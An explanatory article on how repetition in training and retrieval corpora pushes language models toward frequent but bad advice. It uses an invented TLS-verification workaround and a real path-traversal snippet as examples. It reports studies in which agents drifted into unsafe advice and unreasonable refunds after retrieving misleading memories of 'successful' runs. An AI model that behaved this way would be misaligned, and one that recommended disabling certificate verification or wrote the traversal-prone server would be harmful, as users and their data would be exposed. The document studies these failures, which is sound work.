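# Repetition as an implicit quality signal in training and retrieval corpora, and how it amplifies bad advice

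## How a language model turns frequency into probability

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes how likely each possible continuation of a piece of text is. Developers build it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a training corpus, which is a very large collection of documents such as web pages, books, computer code and forum posts. Text that occurs often in the corpus tends to get a high probability from the finished model, and this includes bad advice. Repetition therefore works as a sign of quality, although nobody designed it to.

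The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far (the prompt). The program picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, which is called next-token prediction. The program can pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero.

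Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in the corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels, and that the model has only examples of fluent language from which to approximate the whole distribution. All training after pretraining is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on a smaller, selected set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. Developers usually then train the model on human preferences by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more probable.

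Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a separate collection of documents, the retrieval corpus, whenever a user asks a question. It ranks passages by how well they match the question and adds the k highest-ranked ones, the top-k, to the prompt. This changes the text the model has to continue but not its parameters, so a company can supply its own manuals and logs to a model that never trained on them. Repetition can therefore influence the output both through the training corpus and through retrieved passages that all contain the same claim.

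### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the corpus, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

Take a prompt that occurs several times in the corpus. Continuation A follows it n₁ times, continuation B follows it n₂ times, and nothing else ever does. The model gives probability p to A and 1 − p to B. The total loss on this prompt is

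L(p) = −n₁ log p − n₂ log(1 − p)

and its derivative is

dL/dp = −n₁/p + n₂/(1 − p).

The derivative is zero when n₁(1 − p) = n₂p, that is, when

p = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

The second derivative, n₁/p² + n₂/(1 − p)², is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the observed frequencies.

Suppose the prompt is "For a small burn, use" and, in an imaginary corpus, "butter" follows it 30 times and "water" 10 times. The right treatment is cool water rather than butter, an old folk remedy that is bad for burns. The average loss per occurrence, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

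| Probability given to "butter" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.112 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.787 |

A model that favoured water three to one, as a doctor would want, would have about twice the loss of the model that reproduces the folk remedy at its observed rate. No term in the formula measures whether a continuation is good advice, so swapping the two words would leave every number in the table unchanged.

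The formula also has no term for where the 30 sentences came from. n₁ is 30 whether thirty people wrote one each or one person wrote a page that 29 websites copied. If another 40 sites copy the page, the best value of p rises to 70/80, or 0.875, with no new evidence about burns. The temperature setting can increase the effect of repetition further. At temperature zero, the program always produces the most probable continuation, so one with probability 0.75 appears in every answer.

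The result holds for any number of continuations. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states, as a well-known property of cross-entropy, that the unique minimiser for every context is the corpus's own distribution of next words. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) prove the version expressed in counts in *LLM Biases*, while analysing recommender systems.

### Why real models depart from the ideal

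The derivation keeps a separate tally for each prompt, but real prompts seldom recur word for word, and a language model generalises across them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two predictors of whether Pythia-12B, an openly documented model, answers factual questions correctly: how often the corpus mentions an entity by the name used in the question, and how often it mentions the entity by any name. Both counts correlated with accuracy, the total count more strongly. Frequency therefore accumulates at least partly across wordings, so the n₁ that matters for a piece of advice is larger than the number of identical sentences.

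Capacity is a second limit. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and ran about 8,900 answers through an automated checking service. (Smith co-founded the service; his four co-authors validated it against human raters.) Reference quality rose with model size and with the number of published works on the topic, a proxy for its frequency in the training corpus. Across 16 models of known size, size alone accounted for 42 per cent of the variance, and topic frequency added a further 18.

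Their explanation is that a network has to store more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other, and the model can recall a fact only if its signal stands out above the interference. Repetition strengthens the signal and a larger network reduces the interference, so small models lose rare material first. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references in political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years.

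Smith and colleagues did not test whether instructions behave like references. If they do, a sound procedure that few documents describe would get less than its proportional share, n₂/(n₁ + n₂), because the model might fail to store it. Han and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something similar from the training process. In their simplified model, an item's representation changes early in training at a speed proportional to the item's frequency, so developers who stop when the average loss levels off may stop before the rare items have caught up. It is unclear how large this effect is in a full-sized language model.

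Post-training no longer aims only to match the corpus. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, they matched less well. Kalai and colleagues also note that pretrained models may replicate factual errors in their corpora and that post-training reduces some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Human raters are likely to recognise such errors, but post-training probably helps less when the bad advice is technical and looks as though it works.

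*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports evidence that models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one, even without feedback from raters.

### Evidence that frequency predicts output

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that one can predict where a language model will do well or badly from its training task, which is to predict the next word in Internet text. The model should be more accurate on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones. It should also be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable.

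To test this, they chose tasks with exactly one correct answer, where frequency should be irrelevant. One was a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable sequence of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent. Given a message with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online, GPT-4 turned a remark about something unplanned into the fluent but largely unrelated sentence "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

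McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. The most probable output given the input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). If the first factor singles out one answer, the second is irrelevant. However, a trained network rarely estimates the first factor perfectly, and where it leaves several candidates open, how common each one is in general decides between them. This suggests that common answers influence a model's advice most on unusual questions, where the model has the least information to work from.

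The claim is that some things are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. McCoy and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other models. They also left the effects of instruction tuning for later work.

A direct test needs a model whose training corpus is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used OLMo-7B. Its corpus, Dolma, is public, and so is a long series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They took 1,197 facts in 12 languages, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the object. They then put the matching question to successive checkpoints and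 scored an answer as correct if it contained the object.

After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps roughly as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The correlation was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 steps but had reached 0.95 after 30,000.

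Frequency is a weaker guide to any single fact than the correlation of 0.93 might suggest. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall fact by fact, using one frequency cut-off per language. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, classified 82 per cent of the facts correctly, and accuracy across all 12 languages ranged from 60 to 84 per cent. The model still recalled many facts below the cut-off, including 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common.

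The study also covers only one model. Because it observes a corpus without altering it, it cannot show that frequency causes recall. A document that mentions both France and Paris may not state that Paris is the capital of France. The questions were all about true facts. The derivation doesn't depend on truth, so a common falsehood should probably produce a similar curve, but Liu and colleagues did not measure one.

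Frequency in training also affects whether a model keeps its memorised answer when a RAG system supplies a document that contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined such conflicts in 31 models and found that models tend to favour the memorised answer more when they are larger or the subject is more frequent, though model families differ considerably. Post-training also changed this preference, but in no consistent direction.

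### Copies, recurrence and records

A high count can come from exact duplicates, near-duplicates, or independent recurrence. Exact duplicates are documents with identical text. Near-duplicates share most of their wording, as when someone copies last month's report and changes the date. In independent recurrence, different authors write the same claim or procedure separately, in different words.

The loss counts exact copies, near-duplicates and independent accounts alike, but they do not teach the model quite the same thing. Exact copies repeat the same tokens after the same context, which mainly makes that one passage more probable. Independent accounts attach the claim to many different contexts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if pretraining had presented the fact in several phrasings,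 rather than repeating one. It also describes experiments that injected invented facts during pretraining, where each exposure had a small effect that faded unless the fact appeared again. One copy therefore probably teaches the model less than one independent account, though copies take far less effort to produce. Near-duplicates, which vary slightly, presumably fall somewhere in between.

"She put butter on the burn" records an action, while "Put butter on a burn" recommends it. A human reader knows that the first sentence may describe a mistake. In training, both sentences raise the probability of "butter" near "burn", although a model can learn the grammatical difference between them. When a user describes a burn and asks what to do, the prompt resembles the opening of many such records, so the most probable content for the reply is whatever people in those records did. Fine-tuning the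 model as a helpful assistant may then lead it to phrase that content as an instruction.

Frequency is still useful evidence. If 25 people independently choose between two treatments, and each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better one, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time. For the same reason, the most common answer to a question about spelling or the boiling point of water is usually correct. Frequency matching works well on most subjects because many competent people have written about them independently.

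Both conditions matter. If 13 of the 25 statements are copies of a single page, that page decides the majority, and the chance of a correct result falls back to 60 per cent. If each author has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 15 per cent of the time, and adding more authors lowers that chance further. A collection of records can fail both conditions at once. In an archive of incident reports, for example, staff may copy the previous entry, and a workaround, which restores service without removing the cause of the fault, gets a new entry each time the fault comes back.

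## An insecure workaround in an archive of incident reports

This example and all its numbers are invented. One evening a company's invoicing service stops working. The service fetches data from a payments server over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It has dropped the connection because it cannot verify the server's certificate, a signed file that ties the server's name to its encryption key. Verification confirms that an authority the service trusts signed the certificate and that the certificate belongs to the server the service meant to reach, which prevents an impostor from taking the server's place. If someone switches verification off, the traffic stays encrypted, but anyone who can intercept the connection can pose as the server and read or alter the data, including passwords.

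The company signs its internal certificates with its own certificate authority, and the service failed because someone rebuilt the invoicing machine without that authority's certificate. To fix this properly, the engineer has to find the right certificate file, confirm that it is genuine, and install it where the software looks for it. Turning off certificate verification takes one line of configuration and restores the service at once.

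The company's archive holds 70 documents relevant to this fault. In 60 of them, engineers switched verification off. Forty of these reports are near-duplicates of one template, and different engineers wrote the other 20 independently. Another 8 reports describe installing the missing certificate. The last 2 documents are security standards that forbid switching verification off.

### Why such archives favour workarounds

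For the people on call, an incident ends when the service returns. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020), which analysed 30 incidents from interviews and public reports, counts the response as complete at that point even if someone still has to find and fix the defect. The later work tends to have its own ticket in another system, if anyone writes it up. In one case, old versions of an application had filled a server's disk. A former team member used to run a clean-up script by hand, and nobody took over when he left. The engineers deleted the files and restarted the application, and the study's summary mentions no change to the installation process that had filled the disk.

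A quick step can also fix the cause of an incident. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose new release gradually uses up memory. Restarting the service shortens the delays for a while, but going back to the previous release removes the cause. Only 8 of Sillito and Kutomi's 30 one-line incident summaries mention a fix to code or configuration. Most of the others mention rollbacks, restarts, clean-ups or extra capacity. Some of those steps may have been lasting cures, and the incidents were more notable than average, so the ratio of 60 to 8 in the example is an assumption, though its direction is plausible.

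*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports how often engineers used two kinds of mitigation that resemble the workaround. They ended 7.6 per cent of incidents by adding a feature or disabling one that was causing failures, and 5.4 per cent by raising a configuration limit, such as a timeout, as a short-term measure. Engineers can easily mistake certificate verification for a feature that causes failures, because the errors stop when they disable it.

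Time pressure also affects what engineers write down. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers at Microsoft usually follow no fixed format and put resolving an incident ahead of documenting it. Low-severity incidents get no postmortem (a written review after the event). The mitigation texts averaged 12 tokens, compared with 87 for root causes. Twelve tokens are enough for "disabled certificate verification, restarted service" but leave little room for a reason or a reminder to undo the change, and even a reminder may not stop a model from learning the step.

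Copying then multiplies these short texts. Ahmed and colleagues collected 123,953 root causes and 23,544 mitigations from four and a half years of incidents. Removing exact duplicates left 57,520 root causes and 8,300 mitigations, so almost two thirds of the mitigation texts were repeats. One reason is that a severe outage can trigger hundreds of identical reports of the same event. Templates that engineers reuse for separate incidents also inflate the count, but with near-duplicates instead of exact copies.

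The workaround can also lead to more reports, because turning off verification in one program leaves the others to fail later, and each failure gets its own entry. Installing the certificate in the machine's shared store fixes the fault for every program that relies on that store.

Any harm comes later and is recorded in a different file. If an attacker steals passwords through the unverified connection, the security team opens a case about the theft. That case may never mention the invoicing service, and the original report still ends with the service restored.

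### What a model learns from the 70 documents

Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on the archive. If the model matched the archive's frequencies exactly, it would give the workaround a probability of 60/70, or about 86 per cent. A real model would give a different figure, partly because its pretraining corpus also contains advice about TLS, some of it sound.

The format of the training data can increase the workaround's share. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned their models on pairs, with an incident's title and summary as input and the recorded mitigation as output. A security standard is not an incident, so such a dataset would not include it. Without the two standards, the workaround's share is 60/68, or 88 per cent.

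The temperature setting can raise it again. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Ahmed and colleagues used 0.5 for Code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. At that setting, and treating each recommendation as if it were a single token, the workaround's probability becomes

60²/(60² + 8²) = 3,600/3,664 ≈ 98 per cent.

In their results, frequent text crowded out other wording in the output of two smaller models, RoBERTa and CodeBERT. Both favoured the most probable wording when they generated text. Across 1,780 test incidents, they produced only four and two different mitigations respectively, including "the issue is self-mitigated", even though the training data contained no exact duplicates. CodeBERT still beat three of the four OpenAI models on BLEU-4, a score for word overlap with what the engineers had written. Stock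 phrases can score well on overlap because so many records contain them. The engineers who had handled the incidents rated CodeBERT's mitigations 1.52 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.16 for Code-davinci-002.

### What a search returns

The company could instead leave the model as it is and use RAG with k = 5. Assume that all 70 documents are equally relevant, so that the search amounts to drawing five at random without replacement. The expected number of workaround reports among the five is

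5 × 60/70 ≈ 4.3.

The probability that all five recommend the workaround is

(60/70) × (59/69) × (58/68) × (57/67) × (56/66) ≈ 0.45.

The probability that neither security standard appears is

(68/70) × (67/69) × (66/68) × (65/67) × (64/66) = (65 × 64)/(70 × 69) ≈ 0.86.

By the same method, workaround reports make up at least three of the five passages in about 98 per cent of draws, and all eight repair reports are missing from about 53 per cent. In most cases, then, the model cannot weigh the prohibition against the reports, because the prohibition is not in its prompt.

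Real search ranks some documents as more relevant than others. An engineer will probably paste in the error message, which the reports quote and the standards do not. A sentence such as "services must validate certificates" shares few words with that message, so the standards are probably missing from the results more than 86 per cent of the time, unless the company gives them extra weight.

The draws are not independent either, because the 40 copies of the template have almost the same text and therefore almost the same score. They move up or down the ranking together, so they might take all five places for one wording of the question and none for another. Repeating the same question usually returns the same five passages, so asking again is unlikely to correct a bad result. Some search systems limit similar passages or reserve places for certain types of document, which would make the standards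 more likely to appear in the results.

### How suggestions become new records

Suppose the assistant again draws five passages at random and recommends whatever most of them recommend. At first, this is the workaround about 98% of the time. The engineer on call follows the suggestion, the service comes back, and a new report enters the archive. The table shows the result if every new incident ends this way.

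| New incidents | Workaround reports | All documents | Workaround share | All five recommend it | No standard among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 86% | 45% | 86% |
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 89% | 55% | 89% |
| 30 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 58% | 90% |

The share rises slowly because the archive was already lopsided. It would rise much faster in a smaller, more balanced archive. After 30 incidents, six workaround reports and four repairs would become 36 and four, which also gives the workaround a 90 per cent share.

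The 30 new reports add no evidence that the workaround is sound, because every engineer got it from the archive through the assistant. The reports may still look independent because different engineers wrote them, and a deduplication program could well keep them.

The workaround's share of the archive depends on how the assistant chooses its suggestions and whether engineers follow them. If the assistant chose at random, in proportion to how often each fix appears in the archive, and engineers always accepted, the expected share would stay at 86 per cent. The share rises only when more than 86 per cent of new incidents end with the workaround, which is likely if the assistant always suggests the most common fix. If engineers rejected the workaround half the time and installed the certificate instead, its share would fall to 75 per cent after 30 new incidents.

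*OpsAgent* (2025) describes a working loop of this kind at the computer maker Lenovo. Cooperating agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) traced failed orders to a full disk on a database machine. After the mitigation succeeded, the system stored the case as experience for similar incidents, on the grounds that the mitigation had validated the diagnosis. A successful mitigation does support the diagnosis, but it is little evidence that the remedy was good. Switching off TLS verification would also stop certificate errors and so confirm that the certificate was the problem, and the system would then store a bad remedy with a correct diagnosis.

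Engineering teams also write frequent troubleshooting steps into guides for future incidents, as *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) notes. If a team adds the workaround to a guide without a security review, the archive will contain an explicit instruction to use it.

### Assistants that reuse past incidents, and how researchers judge them

There are good reasons to build these assistants. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) cites evidence that linking a new incident to related earlier ones makes it easier to mitigate, and observes that current agents start each incident without that experience. Reports also contain information that automatic measurements miss, which *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) says includes engineers' observations and actions.

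*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes Auto SRE, a system that gives agents reusable pieces of workflow instead of whole incident reports. A language model first breaks each resolved incident down into problems, actions and observations, and the system groups recurring patterns into these pieces. When a new incident arrives, agents find the matching symptoms and follow the "highest-evidence paths" to the actions that resolved similar incidents. If the evidence for a path grows with the number of incidents that followed it, the 60 workaround reports would make the path to the workaround very strong.

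The usual measures of success would not penalize the system for this. *Diviner* (2026), which reports on an agent for finding root causes in large-scale infrastructure, sets two objectives: less time between detection and mitigation, and less effort by responders before mitigation. The TLS workaround does very well on both. Ahmed and colleagues had 25 incident owners score suggestions for correctness and readability, but not safety. They defined correctness as being helpful and relevant compared with the actual root cause or mitigation, so an assistant that repeated an insecure step would score well if the engineer had taken the same step. One owner's concern about wrong suggestions was that they would prolong the investigation.

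Researchers can define success to include security. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu built an assistant for responding to cyberattacks. They fine-tuned a model on 68,000 incidents, most of which other language models generated from 500 examples that the researchers made in a test network. The assistant retrieves current information about threats, proposes several actions, simulates the outcome of each, and picks the one with the shortest expected recovery time. Speed is again the criterion, but the goal is a system that is both secure and operational, so an insecure shortcut should not count as recovery. However, the model that proposes the actions also predicts their outcomes, and it could misjudge whether a step is secure.

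*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep services running, measures the risk of an agent's interventions directly. Suppose an agent carries out e actions, of which o reach beyond the part of the system that the incident affected, and also attempts f forbidden ones. Its risk score is then

(o + f)/(e + f).

Forbidden actions include reading protected secrets and deleting the benchmark's own workspace. Switching off verification in the invoicing service would be within scope, so it would add to the risk score only if the forbidden list included it.

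For now, a person usually decides whether to apply a suggested workaround. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only advise, six investigate with read-only access, and two can make changes. No controlled comparison in production has measured both recovery and adverse effects for either of those two. When a system only advises, an engineer can still refuse the workaround, but may not do so under pressure with five matching reports on the screen.

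### Agents that copy their own records

The loop is easier to study in agents that archive each finished task with what they did, and later retrieve similar tasks as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that answered questions about patient records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

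They then compared four policies for adding to the memory, each starting from the same initial records. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Policy | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add every finished task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
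| Add only what matches the known correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The first two agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, even though the memory grew to more than 2,000 records. To check that copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own actions with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. Under the second and third policies, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent completed more tasks, as one would expect if earlier errors were causing later ones.

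An incident archive usually works like the second policy, or like the third with "the service came back" as the test for approval. The TLS workaround always passes that test. To exclude it, the judge would have to know whether the step was secure, which is harder to establish than whether the service is running.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how models respond to a misleading record of success. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had earned good ratings recommended deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the histories, but leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in more than 60 per cent of cases when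 given them. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the models, so the figure measures susceptibility, not how often this happens in practice.

Telling the models that the memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Such instructions evidently help, but most of the unsafe behaviour remains.

One well-rated record can be enough to start a habit, and an agent can then create the repetition itself through its later actions. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent. It behaved stably until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

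In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), household agents became less safe early on even though they stored experience only from harmless tasks, and none returned to its original level of safety. This result complements Shao and colleagues' cases because the agents' designers had not planted misleading histories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the general problem memory misevolution, meaning behavioural drift in agents that store "successful" runs and later retrieve them by similarity.

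An agent that summarises its past runs into general rules may relearn a faulty rule even after someone deletes it. The rule influences new runs, and the agent may arrive at it again when it summarises those runs. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, but their evidence consists of associations between earlier and later rules, which do not establish the mechanism.

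They propose keeping the runs and their outcomes but discarding each rule after a single use. With Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, this gave a success rate of 54.7 per cent, compared with 42.7 for an agent that stored only rules and 33.3 for one that stored both rules and runs. With Gemma 4 on science tasks, however, storing both did slightly better. Errors can still return through the stored runs. Even if the company in the TLS example withdrew a guide that recommends switching verification off, the reports engineers wrote while following it would remain in the archive, and an assistant that summarised them could produce the same guide again.

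## A vulnerable file-server snippet, from a 2010 post to chatbot answers

The invoicing archive is invented, but a short, real piece of JavaScript has a similar history. The oldest known copy dates from 2010, on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing code snippets. Programmers have copied it ever since, despite a serious security flaw that several people pointed out. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced the copies, counted vulnerable projects on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, and then asked chatbots to write the same kind of program. Most of the answers had the same flaw.

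### How the flaw works

The snippet is a static file server, a program that sends visitors the files in one public folder, such as a website's pages and images. It is written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A visitor's browser sends the server a path, the part of the web address after the site's name. The program joins this path to the public folder's location and sends back whatever file it finds there.

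A path can also contain a notation that means "go up one folder". The function that joins the two paths follows these steps, so a request with enough of them can reach outside the public folder. The visitor can then read any file the server program has permission to read, including password files. This is called path traversal.

Fixing the flaw takes a few lines of code. The program can check that the final path is still inside the public folder, or refuse every request that contains an upward step. The snippet does neither, and because the flaw is a missing check, a reader looking for a wrong instruction will not find one.

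Some copies also load the whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for an endless system file can use up the memory and crash the server.

### How the snippet spread

The 2010 Gist collected 543 stars (users' bookmarks) and 204 forks (copies in users' own accounts), both unusually high for a Gist. In 2015 the code appeared in a document by Mozilla's developer community, where it stayed vulnerable until 2022. Late in 2015 it also appeared in an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Contributors updated that answer several times without removing the flaw. The same pattern appeared under another Stack Overflow question in 2016. One of the two questions has had over 758,000 views and the other over 88,000. Several Node.js courses also taught the snippet.

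Akhoundali and colleagues dated the code in the projects they later confirmed as vulnerable. The yearly number of these projects rose until 2017, soon after the snippet had reached Mozilla and Stack Overflow, and rose again from 2019. A popular free course from 2019 might explain the second rise, though the researchers say this needs more evidence. Both rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so it did not start either one.

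The copies differ in their variable names and coding style, so most are near-duplicates. A few may have been written independently, since joining two paths is an obvious way to write such a server.

### Why nobody believed the warnings

In 2012, a developer commented under the Gist that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. Someone warned about it again in 2018, and another developer insisted that this person had not understood the issue. Under the second Stack Overflow question, a developer suspected the flaw but could not reproduce it, and readers kept assuming the code was safe.

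The testers were probably honest. Most developers test a server with a web browser or with curl, a command-line program for fetching web addresses. Both remove the upward steps from a path before sending it, so the server never receives the dangerous request and seems safe. Curl has an option that turns this off, but a tester has to know that it matters. An attacker can use a program that sends the path unchanged.

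A majority vote among the testers would not have helped, because their shared tools led them all to the same error. One working demonstration would have outweighed all their tests, but according to Akhoundali and colleagues, none of the doubters posted one.

A model that trains on the Gist page is exposed to the dispute along with the code. But the warnings stay on that page when people copy the code, so a project that contains the snippet presumably doesn't include any comment from 2012. Even on the original page, someone responded to each of the 2014 and 2018 warnings with a confident reply that the code was safe.

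### What the scan counted

Because the copies vary, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files that contain a set of characteristic keywords, such as the names of the functions involved. An automatic code analyser then picked out the files in which a visitor's path seemed to reach the file-reading step unchecked. The researchers tried to run each of these programs in an isolated environment and fetch a marker file they had placed outside the public folder. They counted a project as vulnerable only if the server returned that file.

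| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects found by keyword | 40,546 |
| Files the analyser flagged | 8,397 |
| Flagged files that ran automatically | 4,489 |
| Confirmed exploitable | 1,756 |
| Publicly fixed after a report | 63 |

The simplest form of the attack worked on 1,749 of the 1,756. The median severity score was 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, which rates that as critical. The second weakness, the memory crash, affected 484.

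The true number of copies is higher. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and the researchers could only partly work around that limit. Of the 30 most popular projects that failed to start automatically, nine proved vulnerable once the researchers started them by hand. The researchers also left out forks, and the most popular project in their collection has over 5,200 of them.

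The researchers sent full details to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw, which is 14 per cent of those notified and less than 4 per cent of the confirmed cases. GPT-4 had written the proposed repairs, and 1,600 of them passed the researchers' automatic tests. Universiteit Leiden's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports that around 1,600 projects had already been patched, but that figure counts patches that worked on the researchers' own copies. The public code, from which companies collect training data, barely changed.

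Some maintainers said they had not acted because the server was only for development or testing, or because they had abandoned the project. An abandoned server endangers few people, but its code can still enter a training corpus and count as much there as the code of a heavily used one.

### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues tested eight chatbots in two ways. In one, they asked for a static file server without third-party libraries (ready-made components by other programmers), then asked the chatbot to make the server secure. In the other, they began a separate conversation and asked for a secure server from the start. They ran each procedure ten times on each chatbot and attacked every program it produced.

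The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and the balanced, creative and precise modes of Microsoft's Copilot. Cyber Security News' *New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern* also lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, without version numbers. These systems are old, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, GPT-4 from early 2023, and the others from no later than the 2025 study.

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a secure server. The last column of the table leaves them out.

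| Request | Vulnerable, all eight chatbots | Vulnerable, other six |
|---|---|---|
| File server, security not mentioned | 76 of 80 (95%) | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Follow-up request to make it secure | 42 of 80 (53%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Secure file server from the start | 56 of 80 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

Asking the chatbots for secure code helped, but more than half the servers were still vulnerable. Asking in a follow-up helped more than asking in the first request, and only Copilot's creative mode did better the other way around. A follow-up may work better because it turns the task into a review of finished code, which is more like texts about finding flaws than tutorials about building servers. The chatbots may also have improved simply because they had a second attempt.

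The percentages are less precise than they look, because ten runs of one prompt on one chatbot are not ten independent tests. The effective sample size is closer to eight than to 80. Still, a flaw that appears in 76 of 80 programs from several companies' models is clearly not due to chance.

### Did the copies cause the answers?

In Akhoundali's explanation, which Universiteit Leiden quotes as "garbage in, garbage out", the models learned from unsafe examples and treat them as correct. The paper's abstract is more cautious, stating only that the copies "seem to have poisoned" several models. That caution is right because the study has no direct evidence about training.

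The companies behind these chatbots do not publish their corpora, so Akhoundali and colleagues counted copies on GitHub instead of in training documents. The frequency-matching result also requires counts of both vulnerable servers (n₁) and safe ones (n₂). The scan gives a minimum for n₁ and almost no information about n₂. The analyser passed 33,436 files as safe, about 80 per cent of those it examined, but these files are only known to share a set of keywords with the snippet, and many are probably not static file servers. If they all were, a model that matched their frequencies would write a vulnerable server about one time in five, rather than 19 times in 20.

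The researchers also could not separate the influence of the GitHub projects from that of the tutorials and answers that spread the code. A Stack Overflow page with 758,000 views is still one document in a corpus, unless other sites mirror it or the model's developers give the site extra weight. Readers make the code more frequent when they paste it into their own projects. If those projects have the most influence, correcting the page now will do little about the copies already made.

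The ban on third-party libraries probably raised the failure rate. Many programmers would serve files with a library such as Express, whose file-serving function blocks upward steps. Without a library, the chatbot has to write the server by hand, in the style of the Gist. The 95 per cent figure therefore comes from a narrow task, and a developer who asked for a file server without banning libraries might well get the flaw less often.

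Alternatively, models may produce the flaw without copying it. The vulnerable program is close to the shortest one that does what the prompt asks. A model that had never seen the Gist might omit the check because the server works without it, which is presumably why the Gist's author omitted it. Training on human preferences could even encourage the omission. A rater who opens the server in a browser sees it work, but the browser hides the flaw, as it did from the developers who commented under the Gist.

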